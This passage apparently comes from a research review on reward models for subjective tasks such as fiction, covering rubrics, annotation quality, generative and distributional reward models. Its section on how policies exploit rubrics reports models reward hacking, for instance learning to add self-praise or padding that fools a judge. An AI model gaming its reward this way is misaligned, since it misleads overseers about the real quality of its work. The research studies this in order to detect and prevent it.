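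However, the study used no expert-written rubric and applied the same criteria to every text in a task. Gunjal and colleagues found that criteria written for each question worked better than general ones, so an editor who wrote criteria for a particular prompt might capture more than 57%. But the study also counts the judge's own knowledge of rhythm or tension as "written", which makes criteria look more complete than they are. Spangher and colleagues claim only that several other explanations fail to account for the gap, not that the gap is human tacit knowledge.

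### Choosing stories by criteria

To test whether the gap affects actual choices, Spangher and colleagues had the criteria-based predictor and the full model each choose one text from a group, such as several stories written for the same prompt. They measured how much more often the full model picked a text that people had favoured, and called this difference selection regret. It was 6.1 percentage points for stories (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 10.7) and 17.1 points for citations. When their choices differed, the full model was right 1.5 times as often as the predictor for stories and 4.4 times as often for citations. Regret was positive in 13 of the 16 tasks where they could measure it.

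They then pooled 18 AI responses with the human ones for each prompt and ranked them with both predictors. On average, the full model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking, while the top response in the criteria-based ranking was only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria-based predictor ranked first a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and scored full marks for rising tension and payoff. The full model's top-ranked response was a first-person story with no dialogue and a distinctive voice. In general, the full model gave more weight to rhythm, subtext and ambiguity.

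Choosing texts by written criteria seems to lose more of the unwritten part of taste than choosing by the full model loses of the written part. Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. But the full model takes the criterion marks as input, so some of the difference may come from the study's design. The researchers also didn't ask people which of these texts they preferred, or train a policy on either score.

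Motwani and colleagues trained story-writing models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence or character development. The models kept improving on their own criterion, but the stories' overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. An AI judge made these comparisons, but the pattern is what one would expect if a criterion covers only part of what makes a story good.

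### Advantages of rubrics

Even an incomplete rubric may be more useful than a learned score, partly because people can read it. If a scalar reward model gives a good story a low score, a developer can't tell why from the number. With a rubric, the developer can see which criterion the judge marked down and rewrite or remove it.

Rubrics also need fewer labels. Bansal and colleagues had experts grade about 100 query rewrites and explain their grades, then condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) extracted rules from 256 labelled pairs by having a reasoning model explain each choice, then added the share of rules a response satisfied to an ordinary reward model's score. The resulting policy beat GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 21.6% of the time after correcting for length, compared with 15.1% without the rules. The judge was also told to pass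 only concise responses, which may explain part of the gain. But penalising length without the rules raised the win rate only to 16.2%.

Spangher and colleagues' results support the same point. On the small set of editors' favourite stories, the criteria-based predictor had an AUC of 0.605, while a model trained only on the texts had 0.559. On the much larger set of story upvotes, the model trained on texts did far better than the criteria-based predictor, and adding the criterion marks didn't improve it.

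A third possible advantage of rubrics is that they make judges harder to game. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested judges on 150 comparisons where length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. Giving the judge a rubric raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 54% to 75% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 36% to 75%. Training with rubrics can also improve answers without padding them. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment, using expert-written criteria for following instructions, in which the number of responses meeting every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81 and the average response became a third shorter.

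But Yu and colleagues' test used fixed responses. A policy in training can keep generating new responses until the judge wrongly accepts one.

### How policies exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies in medicine and science with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the judges' marks with a panel of three leading models. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

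The judges made similar mistakes in both cases. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, assumed it had made a point it never stated, or accepted a statement that merely shared the criterion's broad topic. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of their reported gains may reflect errors of this kind. Some of the gains are probably real, because in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved on HealthBench for the first 200 steps and had lost only a quarter of that gain by step 450.

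Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge by adding a bonus to the rubric score whenever a response had a certain feature, such as praise for itself. A policy trained on these scores learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. In the instruction-following experiments, it took about 116 steps to exploit a bonus for certain words, which often appeared in good responses anyway, and 478 steps to exploit one for self-praise, which was less common in good responses. Self-praise did more damage in the health experiments, where ordinary rubric training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

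Researchers have proposed several defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each step so that the policy never trains on the same rubric for long, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. When Motwani and colleagues randomly dropped criteria for fiction writing, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

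A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel of models to compare a policy's medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when it judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

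Mahmoud and colleagues think the reason may be that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The same is probably true of fiction, where a story can have a difficult choice, a clear plot and a surprising last line and still be dull.

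## Do better labels help more than more labels?

Written criteria miss part of what people like, especially in fiction, so developers still need examples of people's choices. They can collect more examples or label each one more carefully. The WorldPM study recommended better labelling but varied only the volume of data. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which the AI developer Skywork published in July 2025, tested both more data and better labelling.

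### Sorting 40 million pairs

Skywork's researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public datasets. Language models wrote at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs. The researchers estimated that about three quarters of the pairs had an objectively better response and that only 4.1% involved creative writing.

They sorted the pairs in two stages. In the first, language models made notes on each pair: what kind of task it was, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would probably want, and how an annotator should judge it. For a small share of the pairs, human annotators corrected these notes and chose the better response. The researchers call these human labels gold. They then went through the following loop eight times, adding gold labels as they went:

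1. Train a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled, and test it on the gold pairs.
2. Search the unlabelled pairs for ones that resemble the gold pairs, taking more where the reward model did badly. If it ranked a gold pair wrongly, the search returns eight similar pairs. If it gave the right response a probability p, the search returns 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs for p = 0.6 and one for p = 0.9.
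3. Have several language models label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and combine their answers.

This loop covered about 1 million pairs, and the second stage handled the rest without human labelling. The researchers trained a separate reward model on gold labels alone. They kept a pair only if this gold model agreed with its original label, and either the loop's best reward model or the language models did too. About 26 million pairs passed.

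In a spot check, people agreed with the labels on 86% of the pairs the filter kept and disagreed with the original labels on 92% of the pairs it marked as wrong. When the researchers filtered with two of their older reward models instead, the figures were 71% and 60%.

### Volume with and without curation

The researchers compared curated and uncurated data using an early version of the collection, which had 16 million pairs. The table shows reward models' average scores on public benchmarks as the loop added data.

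| Training data | Start | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated pairs | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Pairs filtered by AI alone | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Pairs filtered with human labels | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs produced a model no better than the one the researchers had started from. With curated pairs, scores kept rising, and the largest gains came in the second stage, which added the most data.

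Small amounts of curated data also went a long way. After training on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, a reward model with 8 billion parameters beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion. (The 290,000 doesn't count the human labels and extra reward models that went into sorting those pairs.)

A closer look at one round of the loop shows where the improvement came from. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, while human labelling added 2.3. In another test, the same annotators labelled three similar batches of pairs under different conditions:

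- When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels added 0.4 points.
- When they also had the notes on what to look for, the gain was 1.1 points.
- When they followed the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants, it was 3.2 points.

The three batches differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with, so the gain from unaided labelling may be nothing more than chance.

Volume still seems to help once the labels are sound, since results kept improving as the curated data grew. Human labeling was a small part of the total. Fewer than 20 annotators, some of them the paper's authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or very roughly 100,000 labels, at a cost of 10 to 70 cents each.

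Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, found a similar benefit from curation when training policies directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. They combined the best parts of five public datasets into one that was 30% smaller than the best of the five and gave better results on key benchmarks. In four of the datasets, a reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the original labels. Some of the other labels must be mistakes, but some may record tastes that the reward model doesn't capture. The benchmarks can't show which, because they test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

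### Do the gains extend to taste?

Skywork's averages have the same weakness. Most of the seven benchmarks in its final evaluation mainly test whether a reward model can spot errors, unsafe answers or ignored instructions. Only one, the preference half of PPE, consists entirely of ordinary users' choices. It uses about 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The other half of PPE uses questions with known answers, so the two halves can be compared.

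| Reward model | Users' votes (%) | Known answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 69.5 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, plus 14 million reversed pairs | 79.8 | 87.2 |

Accuracy on the votes rose with every increase in the size of the Qwen3 models, by between 1 and 1.6 points per doubling. The gains were smaller than on known answers, but the trend was clear, unlike in WorldPM's results. The last two rows suggest that more data helped too, since adding 14 million rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised accuracy on the votes by 2.5 points. The choice of base model made a larger difference. With the same data and number of parameters, Llama scored 6.7 points higher than Qwen3, which is more than Qwen3 gained from a 13-fold increase in size.

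This test is probably very close to the one WorldPM used, because an older reward model, ArmoRM, scored 60.6% on this test and 60.2% on WorldPM's. If so, disagreement between voters can explain at most about 20 of the 37 errors WorldPM made per 100 votes. The limit based on DualEval's results was 26.

But many Arena votes concern questions with right answers, so a reward model can improve on them by getting better at spotting mistakes. The researchers also measured how often different labelling methods reproduced the gold labels, and reported the results for objective and subjective pairs separately.

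| Labelling method | Objective pairs (%) | Subjective pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75 | 63 |
| People without AI tools | 81 | 76 |
| Language models with human curation | 87 | 77 |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93 | 84 |

Combining people with language models improved on people alone by 6 points for objective pairs but only 1 point for subjective ones. This is probably because annotators can use a search engine to confirm a date but not to decide which of two poems is better. Examples of earlier human choices helped about equally with both kinds of pair, adding 6 and 7 points. For subjective pairs, the useful part of the method is probably the examples rather than the fact-checking.

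Even the subjective figures may be weak evidence about hard questions of taste. The gold labels came from Skywork's own protocol, so a method could score well by reproducing its tendencies. Annotators also gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide. They spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, while someone reading 250 words a minute would need about nine minutes to read an average English pair from WritingPreferenceBench.

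### Experts or crowds?

Skywork's protocol changed several things at once, so Nvidia's HelpSteer projects, which pay people to compare chatbot responses, provide more evidence about individual decisions. The largest, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), collected 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in other languages.

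The best reward models trained on these pairs scored about 5 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained from the same starting point on three earlier datasets. Yet a model trained only on the engineers' pairs scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, compared with 66.7% for a model trained only on the science pairs. The engineers' expertise didn't make up for a mismatch between their instructions and the test. They had been told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench only tests whether the code works.

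Choosing between expert and crowd labels for creative writing partly means choosing whose taste to follow. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) used a language model to score passages for novelty and for whether their expressions made sense in context. The novelty scores predicted the preferences of both experts and Chatbot Arena visitors, but the scores for making sense predicted only the visitors' preferences. This may be because the two groups disagree about which unusual phrases work.

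Experts are also expensive, so researchers have mostly used them for small datasets. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) hired professional screenwriters to judge a test set of 500 pairs of stories. Xia and colleagues used annotators who were studying English, and reviewed a random sample of their work after every 50 groups of stories. The labels and the software for collecting them cost about $10,000. A few thousand expert labels could still guide AI labellers in a loop like Skywork's, although nobody has shown that this works for fiction.

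### How many people should judge each pair?

Three to five annotators labeled each HelpSteer3 pair. Whether the extra annotators are worth the money depends on how divided people are. If 80% of people prefer story A, a single annotator will pick B 20% of the time, and the majority of three annotators will pick B only about 10% of the time. If only 60% prefer A, using three annotators instead of one lowers the chance of picking B from 40% to about 35%, at three times the cost. So extra annotators help less on pairs where the choice is mostly a matter of taste.

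The alternative is to spend the same money on more pairs. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared the two options using three collections of emotion labels. In the first collection, one extra label on an item reduced the log loss in predicting other people's labels by 0.583, and a second reduced it by only 0.221. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget across more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. Preference pairs differ from emotion labels, but the same pattern should apply to them.

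The answer may differ if the aim is to learn how divided people are. Three labels can't distinguish a 60/40 split from an 80/20 one. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tests panels of 3 to 100 annotators and finds that the number needed depends on how success is measured. Test sets also need more annotators per pair than training sets do, because a reward model can average out errors across many training pairs, but a wrong test label makes a correct prediction count as an error.

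Developers can also get more information from each annotator by asking for the best of several responses. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends this when human labels are scarce, and recommends smaller groups and more comparisons when AI judges make labels cheap. Finding the best of eight responses in a knockout tournament takes seven comparisons. The paper puts the number at about log₂ N, or three for eight responses, but that counts the rounds. The difference may not matter for images, since people can take in eight at a glance, but an annotator judging stories has to read all eight.

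### Choices or ratings?

Annotators can choose between two responses or rate each one separately. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators do both for the same pairs. The annotators rated each response on five-point scales, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't call a tie.

The choices revealed differences that the ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. To use the strength of a preference, the researchers multiplied the usual Bradley–Terry loss by m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

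loss = −m × log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Weighting each choice by the strength of the preference has the same effect as showing the model a strong preference three times. On RewardBench, a model trained on choices alone scored 91.5%, and weighting the choices by strength raised this to 92.7%. A model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and training on ratings and then on choices gave 93.7%. The format of the labels mattered little as long as the model used all the information in them. But RewardBench contains few questions of taste, and a rating might miss a preference for one of two equally "helpful" poems.

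### Should annotators give reasons?

Annotators on both HelpSteer projects wrote short reasons for their choices. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used these to train a generative model to write a reason and then a verdict, and it scored 88.1% on RewardBench. The same kind of model scored 90.0% when it learned only from the verdicts. Training on one person's reason for each pair gave 86.1%, which was worse than using several people's. The researchers warn that their dataset was small and that annotators wrote in whatever form they liked.

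Annotators' reasons may be more useful for checking a model's critique than as text to imitate. For *Outcome Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), three annotators wrote separate analyses of each pair of creative texts, and a language model merged them into a checklist. Another model then counted how many of its points a reward model's critique covered. Checks of this kind helped with story preferences in the EnGRICH experiments.

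However, merging has a drawback. The language model removes vague remarks and resolves conflicts between annotators. If a reader can only say that a story feels flat, that remark may be the first it removes.

### Stated criteria or free choice?

Telling annotators what to look for makes them more consistent. The three annotators for *DocReward* (2025), a reward model for the layout and style of documents, agreed closely because they followed explicit rules, such as treating extremely narrow margins as unprofessional. The study concludes that the labels don't depend on the annotators' backgrounds. That is useful for enforcing a house style, but it also means the labels contain little of the annotators' own taste.

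Criteria can also be hard to write. Annotators in Jin and colleagues' project wrote criteria for each comparison, and the researchers discarded 23% of the items for invalid criteria before looking for conflicting choices.

The HelpSteer3 code pairs show how strongly labelling instructions can shape a reward model. RM-Bench tests whether a model can recognise the better of two responses when that response has more detail and formatting than the other (easy) and when it has less (hard). The model trained on the engineers' HelpSteer3 pairs scored 94.0% on the easy version and 52.2% on the hard one. It had apparently learned to favour well-presented code, a preference the instructions had encouraged.

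Skywork's annotators worked from criteria that language models had drafted for each pair. The researchers acknowledge that this makes labels more consistent but may leave out minority preferences. Since written criteria seem to miss part of what makes a story popular, labels based on them may miss it too. One compromise would be to give annotators criteria for facts and explicit requirements, and let them use their own preferences for everything else.

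### What to do when annotators disagree

Both HelpSteer projects remove most disagreement between annotators. They score each choice from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), keep the three scores closest to each other, and average them. They drop the pair of responses if those three scores span more than two points. For example, if four annotators give −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they drop the pair. If three annotators give −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to zero and they don't train on the pair.

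In the earlier project, this processing raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The increase doesn't mean that the annotators became more reliable, because keeping the closest three of five scores would raise agreement even if everyone had answered at random. Wang, Zeng and colleagues explain that a large disagreement suggests that the task was "overly subjective" or that someone had missed something important. Leaving out overly subjective pairs is reasonable in a dataset about helpfulness, but in a dataset about taste it removes much of what the model is supposed to learn.

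Developers can't tell from the labels alone whether annotators disagree because some were careless or because their preferences differ. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and chooses at random on the others, which can make a clear favourite look contentious. If annotators judged some pairs twice, developers could remove the careless annotators and record real disagreement as the share of people who chose each response.

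### The case for choices people make anyway

Some researchers doubt that paid annotation is the right way to teach a model taste. Paid annotators choose on request, under instructions that reflect the developer's views, and a model trained on a small group's choices may learn that group's quirks. WorldPM therefore recommends learning from choices people make naturally.

Spangher and colleagues make a similar case for what they call found judgments. A young academic learns what a field values partly by seeing which papers journals accept and which win prizes, and a model could learn the same way. These judgments have real consequences, and there are far more of them than anyone could pay annotators to produce. Some, such as literary prizes and editors' selections, also come from experts.

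HelpSteer3 offers some evidence that paid annotators' judgments may depend on which company employs them. Annotators from one company often called a response clearly better, while those from another, who judged the non-English pairs, were more cautious. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its staff to give strong judgments, although the prompts also differed.

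The reward model trained on English pairs preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was long. The model trained on the other languages dropped only from 84.7% to 78.3%. A model trained on the 8,063 non-English pairs alone scored 82.4% on RM-Bench. Adding the other 32,000 or so pairs, which were collected under nearly the same careful procedure, lowered the score to 78.5%.

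Labels taken from people's natural choices may cost nothing, but they have flaws too, and the data takes a lot of work to clean. *Beyond Correctness* criticises LitBench for treating Reddit upvotes as a measure of quality. Spangher and colleagues had to strip signatures, links and automatic notices from their texts and correct for features such as posting time.

Skywork's researchers made the most direct comparison by training the same kind of reward model on each of the popular public datasets. The table compares HelpSteer3 with two sets of Arena votes.

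| Training data | Users' votes (%) | RM-Bench (%) | Average of seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 65.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| 55,000 Arena votes | 67.1 | 55.6 | 62.5 |
| 100,000 Arena votes | 69.4 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| All the public datasets combined | 65.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 |

The larger set of Arena votes predicted Arena votes better than any other dataset, and beat all the datasets combined by 4 points. It did much worse on RM-Bench, where a model has to ignore length and formatting. So natural choices were the best source for learning what Arena voters like, including long, well-formatted answers. They are better labels only if the developer wants to please those voters.

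An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Skywork's curated collection did better still, predicting 77.3% of the votes, 8 points more than the model trained on votes alone, and scoring 92.8% on RM-Bench. But the collection has 26 million pairs and may well include some Arena votes, so the result doesn't show that paid annotators' labels predict the public's taste better than the public's own votes do.

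## Which preference models do better than a single score?

Even with good labels, a scalar reward model has to reduce all readers' opinions of a story to one number. The WorldPM study recommended other kinds of preference model but didn't test any. Other researchers have tried models that write out their reasoning, compare a response with an example, predict how much readers will disagree, or learn one person's taste.

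### Reasoning before the verdict

Some generative reward models work out what matters in a request before they judge the responses. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first classifies each prompt as a reasoning task or a chat task. For a reasoning task, such as a maths problem, the model solves the problem and compares both responses with its own solution. For a chat task, which covers most open-ended requests, it writes weighted criteria and judges the responses against them. When comparing two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy a weight of 40%, completeness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It then marked one answer down partly for listing vision loss, although the disease can damage the eyes. Developers can spot such mistakes in the model's written reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't prevent them.

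The model first learns to imitate about 8,700 example judgments written by stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is then trained with reinforcement learning on 64,000 preference pairs, with a reward of 1 if it picks the labelled winner and −1 if it doesn't. This treats the label as the correct answer even when the choice was a matter of taste.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for the 32-billion-parameter version, before and after training.

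| Category | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.8 | 95.3 |
| Hard chat | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety | 86.8 | 91.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.3 | 95.2 |

None of these categories isolates taste, but results on RM-Bench, which controls for style, hint that RM-R1 may help less with taste than with maths. The best RM-R1 model scored 91.8% on maths, 20 points above the best scalar model. On chat, the lead was only 4 points (75.6% to 71.3%), on just 129 prompts. In one series of RM-R1 models, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the maths score from 75.4% to 80.2% but left the chat score unchanged.

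To test whether reasoning itself helped, Chen and colleagues trained two models on the same 9,000 or so examples. The model trained only on the verdicts averaged 76.6% across three benchmarks, while the one also trained on the written judgments averaged 79.2%. Some of that gain may come from knowledge in the stronger models' text.

These results also suggest why two RM-R1 models of the same size differed by 25 points on WritingPreferenceBench. The better one started from an ordinary chat model and imitated the example judgments. The other skipped that stage because it started from a DeepSeek model that could already reason at length. The DeepSeek-based model did much better on maths (83.9% to 67.0%) but much worse on RMB, which covers many everyday requests (55.1% to 66.4%). A small model can evidently reason well about maths without having learned what to look for in a story. Chen and colleagues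 observe that weaker models often fail to discover good criteria for chat through reinforcement learning alone.

The main drawback is the computation required. RM-R1 can generate up to 8,192 tokens per judgment, and its accuracy fell with a lower limit. Developers can avoid some of the delay by having the policy generate its next batch of responses while the reward model judges the current one.

### Judging the same response several times

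A model that writes its reasoning can also judge the same response repeatedly and reach different verdicts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, use this in DeepSeek-GRM, which drafts principles for each request and then gives every response a whole number from 1 to 10. With k judgments, the final score of a response is the sum

S = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ.

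Suppose three judgments give story A scores of 7, 6 and 8, and story B scores of 7, 8 and 5. The first judgment is a tie and the other two conflict, but A wins on total score, 21 to 20. Each judgment may draw on different principles, so the total can reflect more aspects of the story than a single score. Running a scalar model again adds no information because it gives the same score every time.

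Liu and colleagues found that good principles help a model judge responses, but that a model doesn't reliably write them. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own, and 77.8% with principles that the researchers had kept because they led to the right verdict. Gemma-2-27B, a weaker model, scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% in the same three conditions. DeepSeek-GRM's training therefore rewards principles and analysis that lead the model to give the best response the highest score. A second model, trained to recognise correct judgments, helps filter out poor ones before the scores are added up.

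Taking the majority of repeated judgments reduces a reward model's random error, but it can't correct a preference that readers don't share. If each judgment has an independent 60% chance of favouring the story that readers prefer, a majority of nine will favour it 73% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, for example because the model scores quiet stories too low, the majority will favour the story readers prefer only 27% of the time, and adding more judgments would lower that figure further.

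A single score can also predict popular taste well. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a scalar model with 27 billion parameters predicted 68.3% of Chatbot Arena votes, ahead of GPT-4o at 67.1% and every other public model on their list. The same model scored only 57.9% on RMB, where Chen and colleagues list DeepSeek-GRM at 69.0%.

### Generative models trained on stories

*Rewarding Creativity* compares the two kinds of model on the same task, predicting which of two story continuations a professional screenwriter prefers. Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed each training pair twice, with the order of the stories swapped. The researchers kept about 1,400 analyses that reached the labelled verdict both times and trained the generative model to imitate them. They then trained it on its own verdicts for the remaining pairs, along with other pairs on which several language models agreed. This second stage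 gave more weight to confident mistakes and to correct verdicts made with low confidence, and less to confident correct ones.

| Parameters | Scalar (%) | Generative, imitation only (%) | Generative, with reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 51.8 | 58.2 | 64.5 |
| 14 billion | 53.2 | 61.8 | 66.7 |
| 32 billion | 54.1 | 63.1 | 68.3 |

The generative models scored far higher than the scalar models, which did barely better than guessing. The largest generative model also outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (62.0%). But the scalar models may have had too little training data. The human-labelled set had just over 4,000 pairs, whereas a scalar model reached 78% on LitBench after training on almost 44,000. The paper also contradicts itself about who labelled the training pairs, naming screenwriters in one place and language models in another.

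In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model on the LitBench pairs and 6,000 pairs of short Chinese greetings. The model writes criteria for each prompt, such as atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. The researchers swapped the order of half the training pairs to stop the model favouring whichever text came first.

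On LitBench, a test of readers' taste, Wei and colleagues' model scored 72.8% with 0.6 billion parameters, 77.6% with 1.7 billion, 79.6% with 4 billion and 80.7% with 8 billion, so each increase in size helped less than the one before. The paper describes these scores as agreement with AI judges, but they probably measure agreement with readers, because its score of 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet matches the 73% that Claude scored against readers' votes in the original study. Wei and colleagues compared their model with untrained versions and general-purpose judges, but not with a version that skipped the criteria, so it isn't clear how much the criteria contributed.

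The best generative model leads the scalar one by about 3 points on LitBench, compared with 14 on the screenwriters' test. In the original LitBench experiments, training models to reason first lowered accuracy. Reasoning may help most when labels are scarce, which would explain all three results. A language model has already learned a good deal about plot and character, and writing an analysis helps it use that knowledge. With tens of thousands of labels, a scalar model can learn much of what it needs directly from them.

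A model that only compares pairs is also awkward to use in reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each response. *Rewarding Creativity* solves this by picking one response at random from each group and giving each of the others +1 if it beats that response and −1 if it doesn't. This reward is coarse and depends partly on the random pick.

### Comparing a response with an example

POLAR, the reward model Dou describes, estimates how likely a response is to have come from the same policy as a reference response, rather than how good the response is. It scales according to a power law and scores high on creative writing, which seems to contradict the claim that subjective tasks resist scaling.

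The first stage of training needs no human labels. One language model writes two continuations of a passage, A₁ and A₂, and a different model writes a third, B. POLAR learns to give the two by the same model a higher score than the mismatched pair, using the loss

−log sigmoid(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B)).

The larger version of POLAR trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of text from 184 models and training snapshots. In the second stage, people ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts, and POLAR learned to rate the second-best response as closer to the best one than the worst response is. When training a policy, the developer supplies a good response to each prompt, and POLAR rewards the policy for producing responses close to it.

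The power law describes the first stage. Across five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss was

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425),

where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would have a loss about 9% lower. But this loss measures how well POLAR can tell which texts came from the same model, a question with a right answer. On creative writing, the versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters both scored 85.5%.

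The creative writing test was also much easier than WorldPM's tests. For each item, POLAR saw the top-ranked response as a reference and had to pick the better of the next two. OpenAI's text-embedding model, which only measures how similar two texts are, got 78.1% by choosing the response closer to the reference. The reported scores suggest that the test had only 76 pairs, which would put the margin of error at about 8 points, so POLAR's lead over the embedding model could be chance. On role-playing, another creative task, POLAR's smaller version tied with the embedding model at 70.6%, while an ordinary reward model scored 75.0% without a reference.

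The reference, together with training in how to use it, probably contributed most to the high score. Older reward models gained much less from seeing the reference, reaching only 60.5%. The large-scale first stage doesn't explain the score. After that stage alone, the smaller model got 64.5% on creative writing. Models that skipped it and trained only on the human rankings were still competitive at predicting preferences, although they were less useful for training policies.

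POLAR therefore doesn't overturn WorldPM's finding, but it does show that an example of what people like can make the next judgment much easier. For a story, though, the example may discourage originality. One of Dou's prompts asks for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. An exact copy of the reference scored 0.5. A different summary that was also short, witty and accurate scored −6.9, hardly better than the −7.7 for a near-copy that wrongly said the book had wizards. Dou suggests using several references for open-ended prompts, which should help but would cost more.

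The first stage also takes a lot of compute. It took about 160,000 GPU-hours for the larger model, while training on human rankings took about 8 GPU-hours (half an hour on 16 GPUs).

### Predicting how much readers will disagree

When readers disagree, a reward model can predict a range of opinions. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed how ordinary training turns mixed preferences into a Borda count, proposed models of this kind. In one version, the model gives each response an average score μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a reader picks A is

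P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. Training uses the same preference pairs and log loss as before, and predicting a second number adds almost no compute.

Suppose a magazine has two equal groups of readers. Story C is competent and story B is dull, and 90% of all readers prefer C to B. Story A is experimental, and one group likes it more than both B and C while the other likes it less than both. The table compares the best possible single scores with a model that gives each story an average and a spread. A has an average of 0 and a spread of 10, while B and C have averages of −0.9 and 0.9, each with a spread of 1.

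| Comparison | Readers | Single scores | Average and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | 90% | 76% | 90% |
| C over A | 50% | 64% | 54% |
| A over B | 50% | 64% | 54% |

A single score has to place A between B and C, so it underestimates how strongly readers prefer C to B. The spread lets the model treat A as divisive instead of mediocre. The average log loss falls from 0.619 to 0.572, where the minimum is 0.570. Accuracy doesn't change, because readers split evenly on both comparisons with A.

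The formula assumes that opinions of the two stories are unrelated. Suppose the magazine receives a second experimental story, and every reader thinks it is 2 points better than A. With a spread of 10 for each story, the model predicts that only 56% of readers will prefer the new story, although all of them would. It can't represent that the same people like both stories. It also can't distinguish a real division between groups from careless labelling.

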